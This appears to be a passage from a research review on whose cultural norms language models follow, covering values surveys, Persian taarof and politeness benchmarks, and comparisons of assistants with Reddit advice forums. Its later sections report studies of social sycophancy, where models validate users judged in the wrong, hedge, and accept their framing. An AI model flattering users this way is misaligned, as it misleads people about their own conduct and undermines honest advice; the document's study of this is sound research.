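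A 60-word description can't determine everything a person believes. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser who knew only the description would have a dispersion retention of about 0.31, because its best guess would be the same for similar people. A score below 1 is therefore not necessarily a failure. But the survey-trained model scored below the ideal guesser's level for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so its answers there missed differences that the descriptions predict.

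Raising the temperature didn't bring the variety back. At temperature 1, the survey-trained model changed 3.7% of its answers, and its dispersion retention went from 0.50 to 0.51. Liu and colleagues also found that models were highly confident in one answer after DPO. Asking GPT-4o for the whole distribution of answers and drawing one at random raised its dispersion retention from 0.61 to 1.34 on a smaller sample, although accuracy fell by 12 points. A model may be able to describe more disagreement than it shows when it answers as one person at a time.

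The Western gap isn't universal either. It never exceeded 0.08 in the Qwen 3.5 9B family, but was between 0.20 and 0.43 for every finished model outside that family. There is more evidence that training models on survey answers makes their own answers less varied. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six smaller models on WVS answers and measured how much the models' answers differed between people from different countries. Real people scored 37.9 on this measure. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards, even though their answers matched individual people better.

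### How far the answers depend on the asking

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the assumptions behind these surveys that a model's answers are stable, that they extend to other issues, and that a prompt can steer the model toward a particular culture's views. It tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using surveys other than the ten-question map.

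In tests of stability, reversing the order of the options, or having the model reply with a number instead of words, often shifted its answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Models also chose between cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for instance, individualist or collectivist. When the models had to give reasons before choosing, their preferences changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions.

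Khan and colleagues also tested a report by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. They found a similar ranking when the model had to prefer one country's citizens. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time.

One study tested whether a country's position on some values predicts its position on others. It sorted 65 countries into groups using all six dimensions of Geert Hofstede's survey, then again using only some of them. The groups based on fewer dimensions matched the originals hardly better than chance. This was true of people's real answers as well as the models' imitations, so the problem lies partly with surveys of culture themselves. If some of a country's values predict its other values this poorly, they are unlikely to predict how people there apologise.

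Steering also worked poorly. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from 15 countries, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was about six times the gap between countries. A prompt they optimised automatically reduced this to about twice the gap between countries. Daryani and colleagues got much better results by naming a country, but they used newer models, asked for distributions of answers and compared positions on only two axes. Wedgwood and colleagues measured small gains over 101 questions, which suggests that steering still works unevenly.

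Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, went back to the ten-question map with 12 models, most of them small. For each model and question, they compared the noise in the model's answers with the differences between models:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{models}}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread of a model's answers when it gets the same prompt repeatedly, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the spread over 30 versions of the prompt, and $\sigma_{\text{models}}$ is the spread of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences between models, which was true in 49 of 117 cases (42%).

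The versions of the prompt differed in how they described the respondent and in whether the tone was neutral, friendly or combative. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved one Qwen model by only 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable differed from its answer to the first version in 25 of the 29 other versions.

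All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were still on the self-expression side of the map. This is compatible with the noise ratio, which compares models with each other, not with Jordan. The ratio also describes a single run of the survey, and averaging over many prompts gives a steadier position. The survey can therefore show that models lean towards self-expression, but often not that one model is more Scandinavian than another.

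"Western" describes this result only loosely. Two of the small Qwen models scored as so secular that they were beyond the top edge of the published map, and GPT-4o-mini scored far higher than GPT-4o on self-expression. One reason may be that a country's position averages people who disagree, while a model can give the most extreme answer every time. For example, GPT-4o and three other models always rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10.

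The other two models had no position because they refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B would not answer about homosexuality or abortion in any version, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, would not answer about national pride. In these cases, the survey records a norm about which subjects to avoid rather than the model's values.

### From a Western position back to the training data

Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean towards self-expression may come from the English prompts, training data that overrepresents some parts of the world, and the values of an American development team. They also suspect that human feedback helped make GPT-3.5 Turbo more secular than its predecessor. The survey format may add to the effect if models pick the answer that seems most acceptable when they have to choose one number.

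Nguyen and Ahmad argue that the results don't fit a simple explanation based on training data, because Chinese-made models also lean towards self-expression and the Arabic model didn't produce a position. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a Chinese company's model may have trained on a lot of English text, and the developer's nationality doesn't show whose example replies the model imitated.

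Comparing stages of training is more informative, but the evidence is mixed. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by David Rozado in which finished assistants leaned left while their base models were fairly neutral. However, base models that answer partly at random would also look neutral. Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model already took the same sides as the finished assistant. Ziaei's results concern how much answers vary, not which country's average they resemble. To separate the causes, researchers could fine-tune the same base model once on replies by Jordanian writers and once on replies by American writers, then question both versions in Arabic and English.

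Even if we knew which countries' values a model shares, we wouldn't know which manners it follows in conversation. Tao and colleagues warn that although people's answers to the WVS correlate with their behaviour, we can't assume the same of a model's answers. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) gets a little closer to behaviour by turning the ten questions into scenarios, but it still places models on the same two axes. The question about children lists "good manners" among the qualities to choose from, but the map counts only independence, determination, religious faith and obedience. We therefore can't predict from a model's position on the map whether it will thank, tease or apologise to a user who wrongly insists that there are 90 days between 1 March and 1 June.

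## Tests of politeness across languages and cultures

Language models usually sound polite, but they often break a particular community's rules of politeness. On a test of Persian etiquette, five models from 2024 gave the expected reply about as often as people with no Iranian background, and only about half as often as native speakers. They did much better when prompted in Persian, so they had learned more about this etiquette than their English replies showed.

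### Offers that call for a refusal

Taarof is a Persian practice of ritual offers and refusals. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time", and the passenger should insist on paying. A passenger who says thanks and gets out has mistaken a polite gesture for a real offer. Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested whether models understand taarof by having them play a part in 450 short scenes.

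In one scene, the model plays the neighbour of an elderly woman in Iran, who invites it in for a drink after they have gardened together on a hot day. An Iranian would decline at first, so as not to be a burden. Llama 3 8B accepted at once, adding that "a nice cup of Persian tea would really hit the spot". Many readers would call this friendly, grateful reply polite, but it reflected the Iranian setting only in the choice of drink. After extra training on taarof, the model thanked her and said that it couldn't impose on her like this.

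About 70% of the scenes call for taarof. In the rest it would be out of place, as when a cooking teacher asks a student to taste a cake and comment on it. Sadr and colleagues took the rules from 15 academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed the scenes. GPT-4 judged whether each reply did what the rule required, and its judgments matched human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50.

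The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people each replied to 30 scenes. Of these people, 11 were native Persian speakers, 11 were heritage speakers, who typically learn Persian from their families outside Iran, and 11 were not Iranian. The table gives the share of replies that met the expectation. The last three rows cover only the 105 scenes kept out of the extra training.

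| Who replied | Scenes that call for taarof | Scenes that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models, in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Llama 3 before extra training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3 after SFT | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3 after DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

The models' scores look like those of polite foreigners. Anyone who accepts offers and thanks people for compliments will do well in the scenes that don't call for taarof and badly in the others. Outsiders can also take offence at taarof. When a host said "I won't take no for an answer" and pressed a guest to try one piece of chocolate, a non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

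General measures of politeness miss these failures. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met the Persian expectation.

Some replies were also correct for the wrong reason. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6% of scenes when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when the other person was a man. In one scene it insisted on paying for dinner because it was customary "for the man to cover the meal", although it had not been told that it was playing a man. Taarof calls for insisting regardless of the speaker's gender.

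### How far Persian prompts and extra training helped

Translating the scenes into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6%. Scores rose by 33 percentage points for GPT-4o, 25 for Claude, 13 for Llama 3 and 11 for Dorna. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English versions made little difference to the three larger models. Their scores seem to have depended far more on the language of the scenes than on the mention of Iran.

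In Wedgwood and colleagues' value survey, by contrast, changing only the language did not bring most models' answers closer to those of the people who speak it. Manners may depend more on language than opinions do, because people use set phrases to refuse tea, for example, and a model trained on Persian conversations has those phrases in its training data.

Without any training, Llama 3 also improved from 37.2% to 57.6% on the held-out scenes that call for taarof when the prompt included twelve worked examples. This was nearly as high as its score after SFT. DPO brought its score close to that of native speakers. The training set had only 532 examples.

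These gains probably overstate how well the model learned taarof in general. GPT-4 wrote many of the training replies and also judged the results. The benchmark is based on 30 types of taarof, and most types very likely appear in both the training scenes and the held-out ones. But Llama 3 also improved in the scenes where taarof is out of place, so it did not simply learn to refuse everything.

### Hedging where people would be warm

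Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, collected replies from 156 people and from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all answering in their own words. In each of 208 situations, someone asks for an opinion on something they have just done, such as giving a presentation or writing a song. The instructions state what the person replying really thinks, on a scale from zero to three hearts, and usually whether that person wants to be informative, kind or both.

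They then sorted the politeness in each reply by Brown and Levinson's scheme. Compliments and expressions of interest serve positive face, the wish to be approved of, while hedges and indirectness serve negative face, the wish not to be imposed on. People complimented more and hedged less the more they liked a performance. The models also complimented more, but they kept hedging even when the speaker had loved the performance. Hedged praise such as "perhaps quite lovely" could reasonably lead a songwriter to suspect that the speaker didn't like the song.

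The difference between people's and models' strategies was statistically significant but small. Two language models did the first round of labelling, and the researchers then checked and corrected the labels by hand.

Another group, shown the replies in pairs, still preferred the models' versions 66% of the time. Zhao and Hawkins couldn't find out why, since the preferred and rejected replies used much the same words and strategies. They suspect that raters paid little attention to the situation and picked whatever sounded nicer. If so, preference training on such choices would reward the models' whole style, including hedges that nobody particularly liked.

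In this English-language experiment, the models hedged more than the people did, so they can't have learned the extra hedging from the way people like these participants give praise. It could come from more formal English text, from example conversations or from ranked replies. Critics of Brown and Levinson regard concern for negative face as an Anglo-American habit, but the models' hedging doesn't by itself show that they learned it from Anglo-American training data.

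### One marker, different effects

The same polite form can have opposite effects in two languages. Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Styles across Languages*, collected 22,800 snippets from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss changes to articles, a quarter each in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Three native speakers rated each snippet from rude (−2) to polite (2). The researchers trained a model to predict the ratings and estimated how far each word had pushed the prediction up or down. The importance of a category of words $C$, such as apologies, is the average push

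$$\text{Imp}(C) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of times a word from the category occurs and $v_i$ is the push from the $i$-th occurrence.

Thanks and apologies made a snippet more polite in all four languages. "Please" did so strongly in Japanese but not in the other three, where editors often use it impatiently, as in "please read the archives". Words like "bro" and "mate" counted as rude in English and Chinese but polite in Japanese. Yes/no questions tended to be polite in English and slightly rude in the other languages, most of all in Chinese. If an assistant asks the user who insists on 90 days, "Are you sure it's 90?", the question could seem tactful in English and confrontational in Chinese.

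The result for "bro" is the least certain of these. A program derived the Japanese word list from a Chinese one, and no native speakers checked it, so the Japanese words may not be equivalent. Native speakers of the same language also often disagreed about how polite a snippet was, with agreement averaging 0.186 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The findings therefore describe tendencies among people who judged Wikipedia editors, and friends or relatives may well talk differently.

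Other experiments test how a user's politeness affects the quality of an assistant's answers, which is less relevant here because it doesn't show whose manners the assistant has. For *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), Mehta, Saxena and colleagues built the PLUM corpus of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, ranging from courteous to insulting, and graded five models' answers. Polite prompts improved the average quality of answers by up to 11%, but the best tone was courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o did slightly better on multiple-choice questions when the prompts were rude.

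### When a person doesn't want to follow the norm

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) presents models with situations in which a cultural norm conflicts with someone's wishes. At an Indian dinner, for example, guests should wait for the host, but one guest would rather start while the food is hot. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference, and neither choice counts as correct.

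The six models differed widely in how often they let a personal preference override a social norm. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 mini often did, while Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral mostly followed the norm. Mistral did so even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore it. The models allowed exceptions more readily for reasons of health or identity than for convenience or habit, and more readily in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings than in Asian or Middle Eastern ones. A user in Seoul who asks whether to skip a custom could therefore get stricter advice than a user in Chicago, based on a generalization about Koreans.

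### Speaking as a member or as an outsider

A model can describe a custom accurately but still write about it as an outsider would. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, collected 376,000 questions from 57 subreddits about seven countries, including India, Turkey and the United States, and had three open models answer them. Another model classified whether each answer read like one from a member of the community or from an outsider. All three models mostly answered as outsiders, although Ministral 3 14B answered as an insider about 11 percentage points more often than the other two.

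Answers that sounded like an insider's were also more likely to show empathy or emotion. Pawar and colleagues warn that part of this link may come from how the answers were judged, because a sentence such as "I understand how frustrating that is" can count as evidence of both. They also note that people who post in these subreddits tend to be young and fluent in English.

It isn't obvious that an assistant should sound like an insider, because a program that writes "we always bring fruit when we visit" falsely implies that it has relatives. But the finding is useful evidence about where an assistant's manners come from. On a forum about India, many of the people who answer are Indian and say "we", so a model that continued the thread would often say "we" too. Post-training is a more likely source of the outsider's perspective, though the researchers did not test base models, which could have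 confirmed this.

### Help over several turns

Most of these tests consist of a single reply, but users often reveal what matters to them gradually. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2026) simulates longer conversations with users from 58 groups in ten East and Southeast Asian countries. One user is a Malaysian Chinese father arranging a tea ceremony at a hotel before his child's wedding. He first says he will bring ritual items, and only later that they include incense, which may break the hotel's fire rules. The assistant has to help without seeing the judge's list of taboos and safety problems.

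Each of 18 models took part in 14,610 conversations. On average, the models avoided every listed problem in 81% of their conversations, and GPT-5.4 did best with 91%. Average scores for being helpful, honest and harmless ranged from 3.25 to 4.28 out of 5. GPT-5 mini received the highest of these scores, but it also played the users and judged the conversations.

Tan and colleagues checked the judge against 42 people from the relevant regions. Its scores were within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, slightly better than two people agreed with each other. But they made this check on conversations in which the assistant had seen the hidden information. The check supports the scores in general, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-5 mini favours its own style over other models'.

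Language and training had much smaller effects than they did with taarof. Gemini models scored 0.10 to 0.25 points higher in the users' own languages, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored lower. Fine-tuning two smaller models on 27,860 of the best conversations raised their scores by less than 0.1. One reason may be that taarof is a small set of habits that a few hundred examples can demonstrate. Planning a wedding takes a lot of separate knowledge, and the score depends more on useful advice than on manners.

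### Whether such tests turn cultures into rulebooks

Iranians don't all behave the same way, so a benchmark's answer key can't match what every Iranian would do. Native speakers got almost one in five taarof scenes wrong by the key that Sadr and colleagues used. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in Brazil, Britain, India, South Africa and the United States about the study's scenarios, and people agreed with each other least about their own country. The models were poor at recognising which scenarios divide people, with a correlation of 0.24 at best.

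Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, tried to allow for disagreement. They wrote 48 conversations, each with five possible replies that say the same thing in different styles, for instance from humble to boastful. Three people from each of eight countries picked the most fitting reply. If their choices, numbered 1 to 5, have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the accepted range is

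$$\mu \pm 0.674\,\sigma,$$

with the ends rounded to whole numbers. Five recent models picked a reply within the range about 64% of the time for the United States and the Netherlands, but only 49% of the time for India.

Accepting a range of replies can make a country look easier for models just because its three annotators disagreed more. If all three choose reply 2, only that reply is counted as right, and a random guess succeeds 20% of the time. If they choose 1, 2 and 3, the range runs from about 1.45 to 2.55, which rounds to 1 and 3, and a random guess succeeds 60% of the time. With so few annotators, the ranking of countries is weak evidence that models know Western manners best.

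The taarof result is more reliable because native speakers and models were scored against the same answer key. Any rules that are too rigid should lower the native speakers' scores too, yet native speakers still scored at least 40 percentage points higher than every model. But the key can't show whether a particular Iranian would mind if a neighbour accepted the tea straight away.

Rulebooks could do more harm when developers use them to correct models. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three models received a situation along with a false description of the local norm. Two of them resisted the false norm less often when the prompt named the country, even though the name might have helped them recall the real norm. Llama's resistance fell from 28.4% of answers to 17.9%, and Gemma's fell from 25.7% to 17.1%. Qwen's hardly changed.

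*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) examined short stories that models wrote in several languages. The stories became more alike and more stereotyped when the prompt added that the user lived in a country where people speak the language.

### Missing from the data, or trained away

A model that accepts the tea may have seen too little Persian conversation in training to learn the norms of taarof. Or it may have learned them in pretraining, but post-training then taught it a single style, in which an assistant responds to every kindness with cheerful thanks. The first explanation is common. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), for example, attributes the taarof failures to training mostly on data from other languages.

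Several results suggest that the norm is not simply missing from the training data. DeepSeek V3 nearly doubled its score when the scenes were in Persian, and including twelve examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's by 20 percentage points. Neither change added to the training data. Dorna, which had trained on more Persian text than Llama 3, scored 40.7% in English, compared with Llama 3's 41.7%. A shortage of Persian conversation may still explain part of the gap, especially for the smaller models, which gained less from Persian prompts.

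Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar gap between the answers models can give and the ones they give by default. GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answers "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The researchers compared seven models in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, and most did at least 10 percentage points better when an English prompt named the country than when only the prompt's language hinted at it. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed much of this gap. The questions were about facts, names and customs, so they show only by analogy that a model could be capable of a way of speaking and not use it.

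None of this proves that post-training is responsible. A base model's politeness also depends on clues in the prompt, and a scene written in English strongly suggests that the speakers follow English-speaking norms. The model might accept the tea for that reason alone. To show that post-training plays a role, researchers have to compare a model before and after it.

The few comparisons of base and finished models give mixed results. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the variety of style in human English, while the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave some texts almost the same style regardless of what they were, which fits the idea of a house style. Zhao and Hawkins, however, found little difference in politeness between base and finished models when the models chose from eight fixed replies,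 such as "It wasn't terrible". The correlation with people's choices rose from 0.66 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B to 0.73 for the finished one, and from 0.65 to 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 72B. They did not compare base and finished models on the free replies, where the extra hedging appeared.

Borah and colleagues found that post-training made Llama and Qwen more likely to let a personal preference override a norm, but made Mistral and DeepSeek less likely to. Any house styles therefore seem to differ between developers.

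Local norms also plausibly fade during post-training, given what its data contains. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a model to label 5.6 million pieces of training data by whether they involve a particular culture. About 65% of a multilingual pretraining sample did, compared with 12% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning prompts, 18% of the prompts in UltraFeedback (a set of ranked replies), and under 1% of a dataset for training reasoning. The drop is partly due to the method, since the researchers labelled whole documents from pretraining but only users' prompts from later stages, and deliberately included many smaller languages in the pretraining sample. The labels also don't measure the tone of replies, so a prompt about a Nepali festival counts as cultural even if the reply sounds like American customer service.

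Two recent study designs could better separate the explanations. *CultureForest* (2026) first checks whether a model knows a norm, by asking it to judge a statement of the norm and the opposite statement, and then tests whether the model applies it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trains models towards one side of a cultural value. At each checkpoint, it measures which side they choose by default and whether they can still take the other side when told to. Applying this second design to taarof would show whether a model that politely refused the tea before post-training accepts it afterwards, and whether it can still refuse when asked to behave like an Iranian neighbour.

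## Comparisons of assistants with forum members on advice and conflict

Assistants mostly don't respond to personal conflicts as forum members do, which suggests that they haven't simply inherited the forums' norms. They use the forums' vocabulary and agree with members about clear-cut cases, but they comfort the person asking far more often, hedge more, and are slower to say that someone behaved badly or should leave a partner. Researchers disagree about how much of this difference is flattery and how much is tact.

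### How r/AmITheAsshole reaches a verdict

Most of these comparisons use r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit with over 22 million subscribers. A member describes a conflict, such as one over their refusal to pay for a brother's degree, and asks whether they were in the wrong. Others reply with a label and a reason. YTA ("you're the asshole") means the poster is at fault, NTA ("not the asshole") means they aren't, ESH means everyone is, NAH means no one is, and INFO means the commenter needs more detail. Members vote on the comments, and researchers usually take the label in the top-voted comment as the community's verdict.

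This makes the forum unusually useful for studying norms, because members say openly what they disapprove of and why. But the verdicts come from people who chose to comment and vote after hearing only one side. In the comments from the second half of 2024 that Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used to study moral judgement in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, 63% of verdicts cleared the poster and 27% blamed them. A model that imitated the forum and knew nothing else about a conflict would therefore start out on the user's side.

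### How much gentler the models are

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested whether 11 models protect a user's face more than people do. Three of their measures apply to single replies:

- Validation: the reply tells users that their feelings or views are justified.
- Indirectness: it hedges or makes vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance.
- Framing: it accepts the user's description of the situation without questioning it.

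GPT-4o labelled every reply as showing each behaviour or not, and its labels agreed with those of three experts at least 83% of the time. A model's score is

$$S = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left( s_{\text{model}}(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p) \right),$$

where $P$ is a set of posts and $s$ is 1 if the reply to post $p$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0.5 means that the model does it on 50 more posts in every hundred than people do.

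The table gives separate averages for 3,027 general requests for advice and 2,000 posts from people whom members of r/AmITheAsshole had blamed.

| Behaviour | People, general advice | Models, general advice | Models' excess over people, posts judged YTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 22% | 72% | 50 points |
| Indirectness | 21% | 84% | 57 points |
| Accepting the framing | 60% | 88% | 34 points |

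One poster had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be broke. GPT-4o answered with the forum's own label, "NTA" ("not the asshole"). It also called the behaviour unconventional but well meant, in a manner not taken from the forum.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception. On the posts judged YTA, it validated users about as often as people did and accepted their framing 21 percentage points less often. So a finished assistant can be as stern as Reddit users, at least on these measures. The yes-or-no labels probably exaggerate the gap for the other assistants, because a long reply with one kind sentence gets the same label as a reply that is entirely kind.

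The fourth measure tests whether a model's verdict depends on which party describes the conflict. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the poster, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. Each model then judged both versions YTA or NTA. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the conflicts, ranging from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini to 68% for Llama 3 8B.

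The researchers argue that people would side with only one party, whatever their norms, but this is an assumption because no forum members judged the retold versions. Members clear most posters who tell their own story, so they might well have cleared some of these wrongdoers. The assistants are inconsistent, but we don't know how much worse they are than a forum in this respect.

Much of the same team also studied how such advice affects the people who receive it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed their actions or didn't. Those who talked to the affirming model were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, but they rated its replies about 9% higher. A developer who trains a model on ratings like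 these will move it away from the way forum members give advice.

### Agreement on easy cases, with fewer reasons

A single verdict hides how far a forum's members disagree. Russo and colleagues kept every judgement, a total of 51,776 on 1,618 dilemmas, or 32 per dilemma on average. They had a model retell the posts without the forum's jargon, then asked each of ten models for as many judgements of a dilemma as people had given. The gap between them is

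$$\Delta = \left| P_{\text{human}}(\text{acceptable}) - P_{\text{model}}(\text{acceptable}) \right|.$$

If a behaviour is rated acceptable by 60% of people and in 95% of a model's answers, the gap is 0.35. The average gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models, 0.28 for the best Claude models, and 0.22 for a panel that drew on all the models.

The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When people were evenly split, the gap between the GPT models and people rose to about 0.34, because even the best models often repeated the same verdict, usually "acceptable". The models ran at a temperature of 1, so low temperature can't be the cause. This repetition fits what Liu and colleagues found about opinions, where models became very confident in one answer after DPO.

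The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in both into 60 categories, such as honesty and child welfare. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both groups, but each group's top ten made up 81.6% of mentions in the models' reasons and only 35.2% in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of mentions in the models' reasons, against 5.5% in people's.

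Some of this is unsurprising, because 32 answers from one model are more like one person answering 32 times than like 32 people. Giving models sets of values that people tend to mention for that kind of dilemma improved their match with people by 64%, but telling them to answer as people of particular ages and genders didn't help. The models could therefore argue from a wider range of values, but rarely did so unprompted.

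### Noticing the problem without saying "leave"

Unlike verdicts, advice shows whether the adviser will tell someone what to do. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared responses from four small, cheap models with top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice. The models received only the text of each post, without its title or any mention of Reddit.

The comparison relies on counting words. The leave ratio, for instance, is

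$$\frac{\text{leave words}}{\text{leave words} + \text{stay words}},$$

where leave words include "divorce", "dump" and "run", and stay words include "communicate", "forgive" and "compromise". Another measure compares phrases that permit the user to act ("you can leave") with phrases that only affirm or sympathise ("you deserve better", "that sounds really hard").

| Measure | Top comments | DeepSeek v3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-4.1-nano | Ministral 8B |
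|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave ratio, all posts | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Leave ratio, 153 posts where the forum agreed on leaving | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Permitting phrases for each affirming phrase | 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Therapy words per 1,000 tokens | 2.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 11.0 | 9.5 |

The models' responses identified what was wrong, using terms such as "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as the forum's members did. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling, told her she was allowed to have friends, and advised her to plan her exit. GPT-4.1-nano called her feelings understandable and suggested a conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

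Van Nuenen calls this "recognition without authorization" and argues that it can't be caution about unclear cases, because the gap is widest where the forum is most certain. The gap is widest there in absolute terms, but the models' average leave ratio also rose on those 153 posts, from 0.30 to 0.46, and was about half the forum's ratio in both cases. The models seem to respond to how serious a situation is, but from a much lower starting point, rather than hit a fixed ceiling. The forum's ratio on those posts was also bound to be high, because they were chosen for containing leave words in the comments.

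Asking the models to reply as a commenter on the subreddit closed 48% of the gap in hedging and 38% of the gap in advice to leave. DeepSeek began writing "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. The gap in phrases that give permission grew by 77%. Some models can therefore match the forum's bluntness when asked, but its habit of giving permission is harder to restore.

The forum's advice isn't necessarily better. Its members can't check the story or find out whether the poster can afford to move out, and strangers who say "leave" don't bear the consequences.

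### Tact or flattery

A person can disagree firmly and still show that they understand the other side. Psychologists call this conversational receptiveness, and its signs include acknowledging the other view, hedging, and stressing points of agreement. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, point out that measures of social sycophancy penalise much the same behaviour.

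One study scored replies that told a poster on r/AmITheAsshole that he or she was in the wrong. The more receptive a reply was, the more sycophantic it scored on ELEPHANT's three measures and a measure of positivity, with a correlation of 0.64. This isn't very surprising, since some of the same features count towards both scores. In a more convincing second test, a model rewrote people's top comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict, which stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. The rewritten comments scored as markedly more sycophantic, even though they still told the poster that he or she was wrong.

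In an experiment with 200 participants, readers preferred the receptive versions of people's comments, rating their quality 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. Participants who thought the poster was in the wrong preferred them at least as strongly. Receptive versions of models' replies gained only 0.13 points, probably because the originals were already fairly receptive. Participants predicted that posters would be more likely to listen to the receptive versions, but no posters took part in the experiment.

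To separate tact from deference, Isley and colleagues described each conflict to models twice, once from the user's viewpoint and once neutrally in the third person. A case scores 1 if the model blames the user more in the neutral version, 0 if it blames the user less, and 0.5 if the blame stays the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so on the whole they did not favour the person asking.

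Verdicts can be unstable even when the average is near 0.5, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found that retelling a dilemma from another point of view changed the verdicts of four older models 24.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits. Not all of the changes looked like flattery, since the models often blamed the narrator more when the narrator added a sentence of self-justification.

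Asking a model to be tactful can make it deferential again. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, so it now leaned towards the user. When the model reached its judgement first and revised the wording afterwards, its score was only 0.48. A model can therefore be tactful without favouring the user, but training it to be tactful may also make its verdicts somewhat softer.

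ELEPHANT's results are therefore better evidence about assistants' manners than about their honesty. This hardly weakens them as evidence of whose norms assistants follow. A model that says "I can see why you were upset, but you were in the wrong" isn't flattering the user, but its phrasing still differs from that of a top-voted Reddit comment.

Models with the same name can also score differently depending on how they are accessed. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared current models' responses to the same posts in consumer apps and through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. The average sycophancy rate across ELEPHANT's four measures was 82% in the ChatGPT app and 64% through the API. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic in their apps. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its app, mostly because it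 told both sides of a conflict that they weren't in the wrong 43% of the time there, compared with 82% through the API. Klem and Peters couldn't identify the cause of these differences, but hidden instructions in the apps are a plausible one. If so, part of an assistant's manner comes from those instructions rather than from the forums or post-training.

### Apologising without backing down

A different kind of conflict arises when the user challenges the assistant itself, for example by insisting that there are 90 days between 1 March and 1 June. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14 models and 32,340 replies in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. Each model answered a question, and the user then objected mildly ("I don't think that's quite right"), moderately, or strongly ("That's completely false"), without offering a better answer.

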